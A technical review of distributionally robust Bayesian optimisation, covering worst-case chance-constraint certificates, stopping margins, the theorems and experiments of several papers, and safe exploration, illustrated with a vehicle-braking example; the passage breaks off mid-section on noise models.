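| 1,000 random results | 138,506 |
| First lemma | 7,622 |
| First and second lemmas | 2,370 |
| All three lemmas | 71 |

The direct calculation would take more than 38 hours before each trial. The first lemma cuts this by a factor of 18, close to the 20 expected from replacing 1,000 calculations with 51. Skipping only ranges with probability below 10⁻¹² raises the final time to just 87 seconds, so the calculation can be fast with almost no loss of accuracy. Inatsu and colleagues treat every worst case as an optimisation problem, but the L1 formula reduces each one to a short sum. The second and third lemmas therefore probably matter most for distances that have no such formula.

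### Accuracy, termination and the margin η

The algorithm as described so far might never stop. If the gap on a wet road is exactly 1 metre, repeated noisy tests narrow the interval around 1 metre without reliably moving it to one side. Inatsu and colleagues therefore introduce a *classification margin* η and count a combination as a success once l > h − η. When every interval is narrower than η, any combination that isn't a success has l ≤ h − η, so u ≤ h and it counts as a failure. Every combination then has a label, G_low and G_up are equal for every action, and the algorithm stops.

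In exchange, a combination that narrowly fails may count as a success. G_low(x) is now a lower bound on the worst-case probability that g exceeds h − η, which can be higher than the probability that g exceeds h. The accuracy theorem limits the difference. The user chooses a slack ξ and sets

η = min{ ξσ₀/2, ξ²δσ₀/(8|X×Ω|) }

where σ₀ is the smallest prior standard deviation and no prior variance exceeds 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, when the algorithm stops, no action is on the wrong side of α by more than ξ.

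The proof shows that the slack ξ applies only to certified actions, which satisfy G(x) > α − ξ, while rejected actions satisfy G(x) ≤ α. An engineer who needs G(x) above 0.90 can therefore run the algorithm with α = 0.91 and ξ = 0.01.

A second theorem says that the algorithm stops after at most T trials, where T is the smallest number that satisfies four inequalities. One of them is

C · b_T² · κ_T / T < η²/4, with C = 2/ln(1 + 1/s²)

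The *maximum information gain* κ_T measures how much T well-chosen trials can reveal about g. For common kernels it grows more slowly than T, so the left-hand side eventually becomes small enough.

The theorem's limit on the number of trials can be too large to be useful. With 2,500 combinations, ξ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and a prior variance of 1, η is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since C · κ_T is at least 1 however noisy the trials are, T must exceed 10²². The algorithm may stop far sooner. Inatsu and colleagues set η to zero in their experiments.

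η is tiny partly because of the method of proof. The proof in effect shows that, with high probability, no combination has a performance between h − η and h. Under the prior, a given combination falls in that band with probability at most 0.4η/σ₀. Summing this bound over 2,500 combinations and setting the total to δ/2 gives η = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 100,000 times larger. If no combination lies in the band, exceeding h − η is the same as exceeding h, so certified actions satisfy G(x) > α with no slack. Even with this larger η, the bound on the number of trials is still close to 10¹².

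An engineer can choose η in physical units and raise the threshold by the same amount. To guarantee a gap of more than 1 metre, she sets the threshold to 1.05 metres and η to 0.05. A combination then counts as a success only if l exceeds 1 metre, and the certificate is strict whenever the intervals hold. She may lose some actions that rely on gaps between 1 and 1.05 metres, but she no longer depends on the prior to rule out near misses. Even with η at a tenth of the prior standard deviation, the theorem's limit is above 25,000 trials, ten times the number of combinations. She will have to cap the number of trials and treat any action still undecided at the end as uncertified.

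### How well the method finds safe actions

Inatsu and colleagues tested the method on four standard benchmark functions: Booth, Matyas, McCormick and Styblinski–Tang. Each had one controllable and one environmental variable on a grid of 50 by 50 points. Every run started with one random trial and continued for 200 or 300 more, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. They tried both uniform and bell-shaped reference distributions, with L1 and L2 distances.

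They compared two versions of their method with several other ways of choosing trials:

- random choice
- testing wherever the model is least certain
- the *straddle* rule, which prefers uncertain combinations whose predicted performance is near h
- versions of the straddle rule that pick x by the uncertainty about G(x), then pick w by the model's uncertainty or at random
- the original MILE rule

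The new methods found the safe actions fastest, followed by the straddle rule for individual combinations and by MILE. Of the new methods, the version that uses the modified MILE score generally beat the one that falls back on the standard deviation.

Another test used an epidemic model, in which the controllable variable is a target infection rate and the environmental variable is the recovery rate. The aim was to find infection rates with an acceptable economic risk in at least 90 per cent of cases. After 100 trials, the version with the modified MILE score and the original MILE both performed better than the other methods. The extra calculation of worst cases therefore gave little advantage over MILE in this test.

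In the benchmark tests, α was only 0.5 to 0.7, but large ambiguity sets made some of the safety requirements much stricter than α alone would. For the Booth function with a uniform reference distribution, α was 0.62 and the L1 radius 0.65, so an action had to clear the safety threshold with probability above 0.945 under that distribution. That allows failure in at most two of the 50 environments. For the Matyas function, the required probability was only 0.605.

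These experiments compare ways of choosing trials and provide little evidence of how often a certificate is wrong. The multiplier b was 2 or 3 for the benchmarks and 4 for the epidemic, below the 4.9 to 6.8 that the theorem requires. If the model is right, intervals with b = 2 miss the true value for about 114 of the 2,500 combinations on average, although the label is still correct in many of those cases. With b = 4, the expected number of misses is 0.16.

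The researchers measured success by the F-score, which combines the share of certified actions that are safe with the share of safe actions that the method certifies. It weights the two kinds of error equally. With 20 safe actions, a method that certifies 19 of them and one unsafe action scores 0.95. A method that certifies 18 safe actions and no unsafe one also scores 0.95 after rounding, although its result is much better for a safety certificate.

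### If the model of g is wrong

Both theorems assume that g is a random draw from the Gaussian process the engineer has specified, so the kernel must be correct. The benchmark functions are fixed formulas, and the researchers chose the kernel settings by hand. Good F-scores on these benchmarks suggest that the search works even with an imperfect prior, but the theorems' confidence level might not hold in that case.

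In the road example, suppose the engineer wrongly assumes ℓ = 4. Performance varies more sharply between road states than that, following a Gaussian process with ℓ = 1. Her tests have no noise and she uses b = 2, so she expects each interval to contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time.

| Trials before predicting the wet road | Stated standard deviation | Actual chance that the interval contains the truth |
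|---|---|---|
| Damp road only | 0.63 | 78% |
| Damp and icy roads | 0.34 | 54% |

The second trial makes the intervals less reliable, because the stated uncertainty falls much faster than the actual error. The theorem's b = 4.9 raises the second figure considerably, to 93 per cent, but under the model such an interval should miss only about once in a million cases. An engineer can check for this problem by predicting each trial's result before running it. If far more results fall outside the intervals than the model predicts, after allowing for noise, the certificate is unreliable. Finding no such excess is weaker evidence that the certificate is reliable, because a few hundred trials cannot confirm an error rate of one in a million.

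She could instead estimate the kernel from the data. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025) do this in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, for the ordinary problem of finding where a function exceeds a threshold. After each trial, they update the prior variance, length scale and noise level to the values that best explain the results. This can correct a poor first guess, but their guarantee assumes that the estimated kernel is the true one, and early estimates can be badly wrong because they rest on few results.

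Another line of theory does not assume a random draw. It treats g as a fixed function whose size, in a norm defined by the kernel, is at most B. In the form given by Inatsu (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures Using Randomized GP-UCB-based Algorithms under Input Uncertainty*, the multiplier is

b_t = B + √( 2(κ_t + ln(1/δ)) )

This suits an engineered system better, since a brake is not drawn at random from a distribution. However, the engineer still has to choose a kernel and now also a value for B, and a limited set of trials cannot prove that B is large enough.

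### Beyond a finite grid and wide intervals

The 2021 theorems also assume a finite list of actions and environments. If the driver tests speed settings at 50 and 55 km/h, the certificate doesn't cover 52. A finer grid changes b only slightly, because the number of combinations appears inside a logarithm. It increases computing time more, because the algorithm scores every combination before each trial. Five variables with 50 values each give more than 300 million combinations.

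Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, make both criticisms of the 2021 method. Their own method searches a continuous space for points where g exceeds h, and at each step tests the point with the largest value of

σ_t / max(ε, |μ_t − h|)

The small constant ε stops the algorithm from repeatedly testing the same point near the threshold. After enough trials, the algorithm classifies any given point correctly with a chosen probability, or leaves it unclassified if g is within 2ε of the threshold. With ε at a tenth of the prior standard deviation, a noise variance of 0.01 and b = 2, the required number of trials is about 173 times the maximum information gain.

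This guarantee applies to each point separately. The bound on G(x) requires all of an action's intervals to hold at the same time, so 95 per cent confidence at each environment does not give 95 per cent confidence in the action. The method also has no ambiguity set, and it would need further work before it could certify G(x).

Ishibashi and colleagues study when to stop the search. In their tests on 400-point grids and on scans of silicon ingots for solar cells, the rule "stop when every point has a label" often had not stopped the search by the end of the budget. They attribute this to measurement noise and to points close to the threshold. Their alternative rule assigns each point to its most probable class (above the threshold, below it, or within a small margin around it) and stops the search once the probabilities of error over all points add up to at most 1 per cent. They set the width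 of the margin from the uncertainty that would remain after five trials at the same point. In their tests, this rule stopped the search once the F-score had levelled off.

That approach could also suit a worst-case certificate, because it classifies near-threshold combinations separately. Counting them as failures when calculating G_low(x) would give a strict certificate and a workable stopping rule, but it would exclude some actions whose success depends on those combinations.

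The theoretical multiplier b, which sets the width of the intervals, grows with the number of trials and candidate points. When b is large, the straddle rule spreads its trials almost evenly instead of concentrating them near the threshold. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues, 2024) introduces the *randomised straddle* method, which reduces this problem by drawing b² at random before each trial from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The average value of b is then about 1.25, regardless of how many points or trials there are. The method also works on continuous spaces.

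They define the loss at a misclassified point as the distance between g and the threshold, and at a correctly classified point as zero. The expected loss, averaged over all points, is at most

√( 4κ_t / (t · ln(1 + 1/s²)) )

which goes to zero for common kernels. In simulations with 100 repetitions, the method generally did as well as or better than the alternatives by the end of the runs. On two of the three five-dimensional functions, however, random testing led for roughly the first 250 to 300 of the 500 trials. Inatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the gain over a well-chosen fixed b is not dramatic.

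The multiplier can be small because the method classifies every point by its predicted mean alone and leaves none undecided. For the medium setting on a wet road, the method would count the predicted gap of 1.4 metres as a success, although the model gives a 16 per cent chance that the true gap is 1 metre or less. It would then calculate a worst-case success probability of 0.92 and accept the setting, which the interval method leaves undecided. The average loss can be low even when there are many small errors of this kind. The high-probability bound is also loose, since at δ = 0.05 it is 20 times the expected loss. An engineer could still choose trials with the randomised rule and then apply the wider intervals once, at the end, to decide what to certify.

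Extending the theory of randomised multipliers to G(x) is harder. Inatsu does so for many measures of robustness, including averages, quantiles and their worst cases over an ambiguity set. He also gives interval bounds for the probability of exceeding a threshold, but his convergence results do not cover that measure. The proof requires the interval for the robustness measure to shrink as the intervals for g shrink. The interval for the probability of exceeding a threshold may not shrink, because even a very narrow interval for g leaves the outcome undecided if it contains the threshold. The 2021 method needs the margin η for the same reason.

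## How is the best safe action found, and what is guaranteed?

An engineer who needs only one action does not have to classify all of them. Once she knows that a fast speed setting is safe, she can ignore every slower one. The 2022 method of Inatsu and colleagues saves trials this way. It looks for the action with the highest worst-case objective F(x) among those with G(x) > α. The objective f and the performance g are both unknown functions of x and w. Each trial gives one noisy measurement of f and one of g, and the method models each function with its own Gaussian process.

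In the braking example, the objective so far has been the speed setting, which the driver knows in advance. She might instead care about the average speed she achieves, which depends on the road and which she has to measure.

### Bounds on the objective

The method bounds G(x) with the intervals described in the previous section. It treats F(x) the same way. If l_f and u_f are the ends of the interval for f(x, w), then

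F_low(x) = inf_{p ∈ A} Σ_w l_f(x, w) · p(w)

F_up(x) = inf_{p ∈ A} Σ_w u_f(x, w) · p(w)

For an L1 set, the adversary again shifts r/2 of probability, here from the highest values to the lowest. Suppose tests of the medium setting have given these intervals:

| Road | Reference probability | Interval for the speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.60 | 60 to 62 |
| Damp | 0.25 | 56 to 59 |
| Wet | 0.10 | 48 to 54 |
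| Icy | 0.05 | 30 to 40 |

The lower ends average 56.3 km/h. With a radius of 0.06, the adversary moves 0.03 of probability from dry to icy, which lowers that average to 55.4. The same shift lowers the average of the upper ends to 58.7, so F lies between 55.4 and 58.7.

The bounds on G(x) sort the actions into three groups. An action is *accepted* if G_low(x) > α − ξ. It is *rejected* if G_low(x) ≤ α − ξ and G_up(x) ≤ α. All other actions remain *open*.

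### Choosing the next trial

A common rule for constrained searches multiplies the expected improvement in the objective by the probability that the constraint holds. Neither factor has a formula here, and simulation would again take a separate worst-case calculation for every random sample. Inatsu and colleagues therefore build a similar score from the bounds alone:

score(x) = max(F_up(x) − c, 0) × weight(x)

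Here c is the highest F_low among the accepted actions, or the lowest F_low among the open ones if the algorithm has not accepted any yet. The weight is 1 for accepted actions and 0 for rejected ones. For open actions it is the share of the interval for G that lies above α − ξ:

weight(x) = (G_up(x) − (α − ξ)) / (G_up(x) − G_low(x))

Suppose α = 0.9 and ξ is negligible. The algorithm has rejected the fast setting because tests showed that it fails on wet and icy roads. It has accepted the slow setting, for which F is between 41 and 45 km/h. The medium setting is still open, with G between 0.82 and 0.92, so its weight is 0.2. The slow setting scores (45 − 41) × 1 = 4, and the medium setting scores (58.7 − 41) × 0.2 = 3.5. The algorithm therefore tests the slow setting next, although the medium one would be much faster if it proved safe.

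The weight is not a probability. The medium setting is safe exactly when it stops in time on wet roads, which has an 84 per cent chance under the model in the previous section. A weight of 0.84 would give it a score of about 15. The error has little effect here, because one or two trials will narrow the interval for the slow setting. If that interval shrinks to 42–44 km/h, the slow setting's score drops to 2 and the medium setting is tried next.

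In the simulator setting, the algorithm then picks the environment where the sum of the variances of f and g is largest. This choice depends on the units of f and g. For the medium setting, with intervals of two standard deviations either way, the speed is most uncertain on ice and the gap is most uncertain on wet roads. With speed in km/h and the gap in metres, the speed's variance dominates the sum, so the algorithm tests on ice, which cannot show whether the medium setting is safe. If the driver instead measures speed in units of 20 km/h, the algorithm tests on a wet road. In the uncontrollable setting, the algorithm does not choose the environment, because w is drawn at random.

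### When the search stops

The algorithm has two stopping rules:

1. It has rejected every action. It then reports that no action meets the requirement.
2. It has accepted at least one action, and the highest F_up among accepted and open actions exceeds the highest F_low among accepted actions by less than ξ. It then returns the accepted action with the highest F_low.

If the medium setting passes its wet-road test, it becomes an accepted action with F_low = 55.4. The slow setting then can't be the best action, because its F_up is far below 55.4. The only remaining gap is the 3.3 km/h between the medium setting's two bounds, and further trials only measure its speed.

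The second rule works because a truly feasible action is never rejected while the intervals contain the true values. The best feasible action x* has G(x*) > α, so G_up(x*) is also above α and x* is still accepted or open. F(x*) is therefore at most the highest F_up in those two groups. The returned action has an objective at least as high as the highest F_low, so its objective is less than ξ below F(x*).

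### What the four theorems say

The first theorem covers accuracy. It sets b_t² = 2 ln(2|X×Ω|π²t²/(3δ)), slightly larger than before because the intervals for f must hold as well, and keeps the earlier formula for the margin η. With probability at least 1−δ, the first stopping rule is right whenever it applies, and an action x̂ returned under the second satisfies

F(x*) − F(x̂) < 2ξ and G(x̂) > α − 2ξ

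The proof gives ξ rather than 2ξ for the objective. The shortfall in G is larger because the algorithm accepts actions down to α − ξ and the margin η can add another ξ. To guarantee G(x̂) > 0.90 with ξ = 0.01, the engineer should set α = 0.92. If no action meets the requirement, the algorithm may still return one that misses it by less than 2ξ, so a returned action does not prove that a feasible one exists.

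The same ξ limits both the loss of speed and the loss of success probability, which have different units. The theorem assumes that no prior variance exceeds 1, so the engineer has to rescale f first. If one unit of the rescaled objective is 20 km/h, ξ = 0.01 means 0.2 km/h in speed and one percentage point in success probability.

The theorem holds for any ambiguity set, including one that changes from trial to trial, because the intervals for f and g do not depend on the set. An engineer can therefore recalculate the bounds for a different radius without running new trials.

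The second theorem says that in the simulator setting the algorithm stops after at most T² trials, where T is the smallest number with

b²_{T²} · (C_f κ_f + C_g κ_g) / T < min{ ξ⁴/4, η²/4 }

As before, κ is the maximum information gain after T trials and C depends on the noise, now with one of each for f and g. The proof divides the trials into T blocks of T trials:

1. In each block, at least one trial tests an action whose intervals for g are all narrower than η. Such an action cannot be open. The algorithm never tests rejected actions, so it must be accepted.
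2. Among these T trials, one has a score below ξ², and every other action scores no higher at that moment.
3. The weight of an accepted or open action is at least ξ, so none of them can improve the objective by ξ or more. The second stopping rule then applies.

This proves that the search ends, but the limit is too large to be useful for planning. With 2,500 combinations, ξ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and prior variances of 1, T² exceeds 10⁴⁵.

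The third theorem covers the uncontrollable setting and assumes that every environment has a positive probability. If ice never occurs during the trials, the engineer may never learn enough about braking on ice to accept or reject a setting. The theorem replaces each C with 2C/p_min, where p_min is the probability of the rarest environment, and adds a term proportional to 1/p_min. With 50 environments, p_min is at most 0.02, so T grows at least a hundredfold and the limit on the number of trials grows at least ten-thousandfold. Because the trials also depend on chance, the algorithm is guaranteed to stop within this limit only with probability at least 1−δ.

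The fourth theorem concerns the true distribution. The engineer builds the ambiguity set from the observed environments, using the L1 radius that Inatsu and colleagues derive, and runs the algorithm with α − ξ in place of α. Let F̃ and G̃ be the expected objective and the success probability under the true distribution, and let x̃* be the best action with G̃ > α. Once the radius is small enough, an action that the algorithm returns satisfies, with probability at least 1−2δ,

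F̃(x̃*) − F̃(x̂) < 3ξ and G̃(x̂) > α − 3ξ

Lowering α by ξ keeps the worst case from excluding the truly best action, but weakens the safety guarantee. With α = 0.9 and ξ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees a true success probability of only 0.75, so the action may fail up to two and a half times as often as the requirement allows. Even ξ = 0.01 lets the failure probability rise from 0.10 to 0.13.

"Small enough" means that 2(1 + b₁) times the radius stays below ξ. For 50 actions, 50 environments, δ = 0.05 and ξ = 0.01, this takes about 107 billion observations with the paper's radius, or about 220 million with the sharper inequality from the third section. The theorem's safety guarantee does not require a small radius, because the true success probability is at least G(x̂) whenever the set contains the true distribution. The radius must be small only for the claims that the action is nearly the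 best and that no feasible action exists. An engineer who mainly wants a safe action can therefore run the algorithm with α + 2ξ and rely on the result whenever it stops, with the same confidence of 1−2δ.

Each source of error takes up another δ:

| Claim | Simulator | Uncontrollable, set supplied | Uncontrollable, set built from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2ξ on the worst-case problem | 1−δ | 1−δ | 1−δ |
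| Within 3ξ under the true distribution | no claim | no claim | 1−2δ |
| Stops within the limit | certain | 1−δ | 1−δ |
| Stops, and the strongest accuracy claim above holds | 1−δ | 1−2δ | 1−3δ |

With δ = 0.05, the values in the last row are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Running an algorithm for too long wastes money but doesn't make it certify anything false, so the relevant figure for safety in the last column is 1−2δ.

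### How the method performed

Inatsu and colleagues first used an artificial problem with 50 actions and 50 environments, evenly spaced between −10 and 10. The objective has peaks of height 1, 0.6 and 0.3 at about x = 0, 8 and −9, plus a part that depends only on w. An action succeeds if 0.26(x² + w²) − 0.48xw exceeds h = 5, and α is 0.53. The L1 radius is 0.15 throughout. They compared six ways of choosing trials:

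- random choice
- testing where the models are least certain
- the method of Kirschner and colleagues, which ignores the constraint
- their own 2021 method, which ignores the objective
- a method by Amri and co-authors for ordinary chance constraints, which ignores the ambiguity set
- the new method

All six methods recommend an action by the same rule, so they differ only in how they choose trials. The measure is the gap in F between the best safe action and the recommended one. A recommendation that violates the constraint counts as the worst possible result. The researchers averaged the results over 100 runs of 300 trials each.

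The formulas imply that the actions nearest x = 0 succeed in 29 of the 50 environments. Under the uniform reference distribution, their success probability is 0.58, which satisfies the ordinary chance constraint, but their worst-case probability is 0.505, which violates the robust constraint. The best robustly safe action is near x = 8. It succeeds in 35 environments, but its objective is 0.39 lower than near 0, so a method that ignores either the constraint or the ambiguity set would tend to spend its trials near 0. The problem is a weak test of robustness in the objective, because the part that depends on w lowers F by the same amount for every action.

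In two of the three versions of this test, w follows the mixture of two normal distributions from the third section. Under that distribution, the actions nearest 0 succeed with probability 0.57, above the required 0.53. The robust answer therefore scores 0.39 worse on the objective because it includes protection that is unnecessary here.

The second test simulates an epidemic among 1,000 people, ten of them infected at the start. The contact rate is the action and the isolation rate is the environment, or the reverse. Similarly, peak infections are the objective and an economic risk is the constraint, or the reverse. This gives four cases, all run in the simulator setting with 100 trials and 100 repetitions.

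| Test | Action | Constraint on | h | α | Most environments in which a safe action may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem, uniform reference | x | formula above | 5 | 0.53 | 19 of 50 |
| Epidemic, case 1 | contact rate | peak infections | 320 | 0.85 | 3 of 50 |
| Epidemic, case 2 | contact rate | economic risk | 320 | 0.85 | 3 of 50 |
| Epidemic, case 3 | isolation rate | peak infections | 100 | 0.69 | 11 of 50 |
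| Epidemic, case 4 | isolation rate | economic risk | 100 | 0.69 | 11 of 50 |

The researchers reverse the sign of each risk and shift it, so h is not a number of people. For peak infections, a threshold of 320 on h means a peak below about 125 people, and a threshold of 100 means a peak below about 345.

The new method did well in all three versions of the artificial problem, and in the epidemic cases it matched or beat the other methods. The requirements were mild by the standards of safety engineering, especially in the artificial problem, where a safe action may fail in more than a third of the environments. This ambiguity set also leaves little room for stricter requirements, because an action that fails in a single environment has a worst-case success probability of 0.905, and any α at or above that would have required success in all 50.

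The settings were also far from those in the theorems:

| Setting | Theorems, with δ = 0.05 | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier b | 5.0 at the first trial, 6.9 at the 300th | 2 or 3 |
| Margin η | above 0 | 0 |
| Slack ξ | chosen by the user | 10⁻¹² |
| Largest prior variance | 1 | 2,500 to 100,000 |
| Radius of the data-driven set after 300 observations | 9.0 | 0.15 |

With a slack of 10⁻¹², the second stopping rule will almost never apply. The experiments therefore show how fast the method approaches the best safe action, but not how often a finished run would return an unsafe one. The units of f and g affect the choice of w because they partly determine the prior variances. In the artificial problem the prior variance is 1 for f and 2,500 for g, so the simulator version chooses its environments almost entirely by the uncertainty about g.

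### A high average can hide frequent failures

Most research on distributionally robust trials maximises a worst-case average, with no constraint on G(x). Suppose one brake design leaves a gap of 9 metres on dry and damp roads and 0.5 metres on wet and icy ones, and another leaves 2 metres on every road. The gap must exceed 1 metre, and the L1 radius is 0.06.

| Design | Worst-case average gap | Worst-case success probability |
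|---|---|---|
| 9 metres or 0.5 metres | 7.5 metres | 0.82 |
| Always 2 metres | 2.0 metres | 1.00 |

Maximising the worst-case average selects the first design, which may fail on 18 per cent of drives. If performance has a known maximum D, the worst-case average m does limit the failure probability. Performance is at most h in a failure and at most D in a success, so the worst-case success probability is at least (m − h)/(D − h). With D = 9 metres, m would have to exceed 8.2 metres to guarantee a success probability above 0.9.

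A test on wind-power data by Kirschner and colleagues shows the same effect in a more realistic problem. A supplier promises an amount of energy for the next hour. She earns 1 per promised unit delivered and 0.1 per surplus unit, and pays 5 per unit she fails to deliver. Promising one more unit gains 0.9 if the wind covers it and loses 5 if it does not. If she knew the distribution of the wind, she would maximise her average revenue by making a promise that she breaks in 0.9/5.9, or about 15 per cent, of hours. An ambiguity set makes her more cautious, but the prices still determine how often she fails. A buyer who needed delivery in 99 per cent of hours could raise the penalty to about 89, or impose a chance constraint directly.

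### Methods that maximise a worst-case average

The theory of these methods uses *regret*, the loss compared with the best action, added up over all trials. If regret grows more slowly than the number of trials, the average loss per trial tends to zero.

Kirschner and colleagues measure the distance between distributions by the *maximum mean discrepancy*, the largest difference between the averages that two distributions give to any function in a chosen class of smooth functions. For each action, their algorithm takes the upper ends of the intervals for f, finds the worst distribution for those values, and tests the action with the highest result. They prove three bounds on the regret after T trials, measured on the worst-case problem:

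- In the simulator setting, it is at most 2b_T√(κ_T T).
- If someone supplies the ambiguity set and nature draws w, the bound gains a term proportional to the sum of the radii. With a constant radius, this term grows in proportion to T.
- If the algorithm builds the set from past observations, the radius shrinks like 1/√t and the extra term grows only like √T, apart from a logarithmic factor.

They argue that the term in the second case is unavoidable without further assumptions. If the true distribution always produces the same environment, the algorithm never learns how actions perform in the others, so it may never find the robust action. Inatsu and colleagues exclude this in their third theorem by requiring every environment to have a positive probability.

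In the wind-power test, a rule that guards against the worst plausible environment was too cautious to do well on revenue or regret. An ordinary method that relies on the last 48 hours of data steadily accumulated robust regret. The new algorithm had almost no robust regret, but this is weak evidence in its favour, since an exact solution of the robust problem has zero robust regret by definition.

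The algorithm needs a finite list of environments and solves an optimisation problem for every action. Micheli and colleagues avoid both by using a Wasserstein set. They subtract r·L, as in the third section, from the average of the intervals' upper ends. They measure regret against the best action under the *true* distribution, which is a more useful comparison for someone affected by the result. With a Gaussian kernel and a set built from data, this regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

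In one test, the reference distribution stayed fixed at a mean of 0.5 while the true mean was 0.6. The robust method had less regret than the same method with a radius of zero, although the regret of both kept growing. When the reference came from the data instead, the zero-radius version did very well, and robustness gave no clear advantage. This makes sense because the recorded frequencies approach the true distribution when it doesn't change. On one benchmark, the robust version took 44 seconds for 100 trials, compared with 600 seconds for a method that solves an inner optimisation problem each time.

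*Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (Ramazyan and Derkach, 2026) replaces the single Gaussian process with an average of four that use different kernels, to reduce the risk of relying on one wrong kernel. The algorithm favours actions on which the models disagree, because disagreement raises an action's score, whereas Micheli and colleagues subtract a penalty. Nothing in the score guards against a change in the distribution of w.

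Their regret bound grows like κ_T√T and contains no term for the distance between the reference and the true distribution. This seems doubtful if the reference stays wrong, because an algorithm that had learned f perfectly would keep choosing the best action for the wrong distribution and lose the same amount in every trial. The bound is more plausible when the reference comes from the data, as it did in their experiments. These covered nine problems with 200 trials and ten repetitions each.

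| Method | Regret, Ackley function | Regret, modified Branin function | Average rank of nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 274 | 1,119 | 2.0 |
| Average over the records, radius zero | 454 | 926 | 2.6 |
| Smoothed records, no ambiguity set | 583 | 1,059 | 2.9 |
| Wasserstein set | 652 | 1,050 | 4.0 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy set | 810 | 1,502 | 6.8 |

The ensemble had the best average rank, but Ramazyan and Derkach found no significant difference at the 10 per cent level between it and the next three methods in the table. The two runners-up don't use an ambiguity set. So there is little evidence that distributional robustness improves average performance when conditions are stable. The argument for it is that conditions can change and that some requirements can't be expressed as an average.

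### From a yes-or-no outcome to a quantile

The r·L deduction does not apply to a success probability, because success jumps between 0 and 1 at the threshold. Suppose w is the friction of the road, a setting fails when friction is 0.300 or less, and every recorded day had a friction of 0.305. An adversary with a radius of 0.005 can move every day to 0.300. If the stopping gap changes by 20 metres per unit of friction, the average gap falls by 0.1 metres, while the success probability falls from 1 to 0.

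One way to avoid this problem is to give a stop full credit only if it clears the threshold by at least a chosen margin s, and proportionally less credit if the margin is smaller. The average credit under the reference distribution, minus r·L/s, is a lower bound on the success probability. With s = 2 metres the deduction is 0.05, so a setting that clears the threshold by 2 metres on every recorded day succeeds with probability at least 0.95 under every distribution in the set.

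Another way is to work with a quantile. For a finite list of environments and an L1 set, G(x) exceeds α exactly when the lowest (1−α)-quantile of g over the set exceeds h. With α = 0.9 and a radius of 0.06, ice has a probability of at most 0.08, so the 10 per cent quantile for the medium setting is the gap on wet roads, which the driver knows is between 0.6 and 2.2 metres. Each wet-road test narrows that interval, but the interval for G stays at 0.82 to 0.92 until she knows whether the gap is above or below 1 metre.

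The convergence results of Inatsu cover such quantiles. Before each trial, his method draws a number from the same chi-squared distribution as the randomised straddle method, and adds 2 ln|X×Ω| to get b². For 2,500 combinations, b averages about 4.2 however long the run lasts. The method then considers two actions, the one with the best upper bound and the one that looks best by the predicted means, and tests whichever has the wider interval. For a quantile, the expected regret after t trials is at most

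4√( C · (2 ln|X×Ω| + 2) · t · κ_t )

where C depends on the noise as before. The method recommends the action that looks best by the predicted means, so the engineer still has to check that action with the full intervals before she certifies it. It also has no separate objective. If she uses it to maximise the quantile, she gets the setting with the largest safety margin, which may be much slower than the fastest safe one.

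## Is the system safe while it learns and acts?

The certificates so far cover the action the engineer finally uses, not the trials she ran to find it. The 2022 algorithm of Inatsu and colleagues may test any action it has not yet rejected. A failed stop in a simulator wastes only computing time, but on a real road it can wreck the vehicle. In the earlier example, a wet-road test of the medium setting has a 16 per cent chance of ending too close to the obstacle. The certificates also give a success probability for a single use, whereas a vehicle in service has to stop safely many times.

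### Choosing trials that are safe themselves

*SafeOpt*, which Sui and co-authors introduced in 2015, restricts a search to trials that are very likely to be safe. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, build on it. In its basic form there is no environmental parameter, so performance depends only on the action. The engineer supplies a *seed*, at least one action that she already knows to be safe, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

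1. Update the Gaussian process and calculate an interval for the performance of each action.
2. Use smoothness to enlarge the safe set. If performance changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the interval for a safe action x has lower end l(x), then x′ is also safe whenever l(x) − L·|x − x′| is at least h.
3. Within the safe set, mark the actions that might be the best and those whose test might enlarge the set.
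4. Test the marked action with the widest interval.

Suppose the driver can set any speed, and the gap after an emergency stop shrinks by at most 0.4 metres for each extra km/h. The gap must be at least 1 metre, and tests at 40 km/h show a gap of at least 3 metres, so every speed up to 45 km/h is safe. If a test at 45 km/h shows a gap of at least 2.2 metres, the limit rises to 48 km/h.

SafeOpt cannot jump across an unsafe region. If a vehicle brakes badly between 60 and 65 km/h but well at 70, SafeOpt never reaches 70. Its optimality guarantee therefore compares the result only with actions it can reach from the seed through safe steps.

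A version for random environments with an uncertain distribution would depend on who chooses the environment. If the engineer chooses it, for instance by wetting a test track, she can run SafeOpt on combinations of action x and environment w, testing only those whose lower bound clears the threshold. The ambiguity set is then needed only for the final certificate.

If nature draws w, she should test only actions with G_low(x) > α, calculated without the slack ξ or the margin η. The seed must also meet the requirement under every distribution in the ambiguity set, which a good record under past conditions does not prove. With only 20 days of road records, for example, only the slow setting among the driver's three could serve as the seed.

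The smoothness assumption has to apply to g, because the success probability jumps. Suppose tests at 40 km/h show gaps of at least 8 metres on dry roads, 7 on damp, 5 on wet and 2 on icy ones, and the L1 radius is 0.06. At 43 km/h the guaranteed gap on ice is only 0.8 metres, so ice counts as a failure and G_low drops from 1 to 0.92. G_low stays at 0.92 until 50 km/h, when the guaranteed gap on wet roads falls to 1 metre and G_low drops to 0.82. The driver may therefore try any speed below 50 km/h.

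A trial that is safe in this sense can still fail. If each of 30 trials succeeds with probability 0.9, the chance of at least one failure is 96 per cent. To limit that chance to 5 per cent, each trial's probability of failure must be about 0.0017 or less. Any L1 radius above 0.0034 then rules out every action that fails in even one environment, so in practice the trials would have to succeed in all of them. The intervals must also hold at every trial, because the algorithm uses them to choose each action. The engineer therefore cannot use a smaller multiplier b by checking only the final list.

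### Measurement errors during safe trials

Most versions of SafeOpt calculate their intervals by assuming that large measurement errors are no more common than under a normal distribution and that the noise is equally strong for every action. Tokmak and colleagues instead let the engineer supply any noise distribution that a computer can sample. At each trial, their algorithm draws a batch of simulated errors and takes the largest as a bound on the real error.

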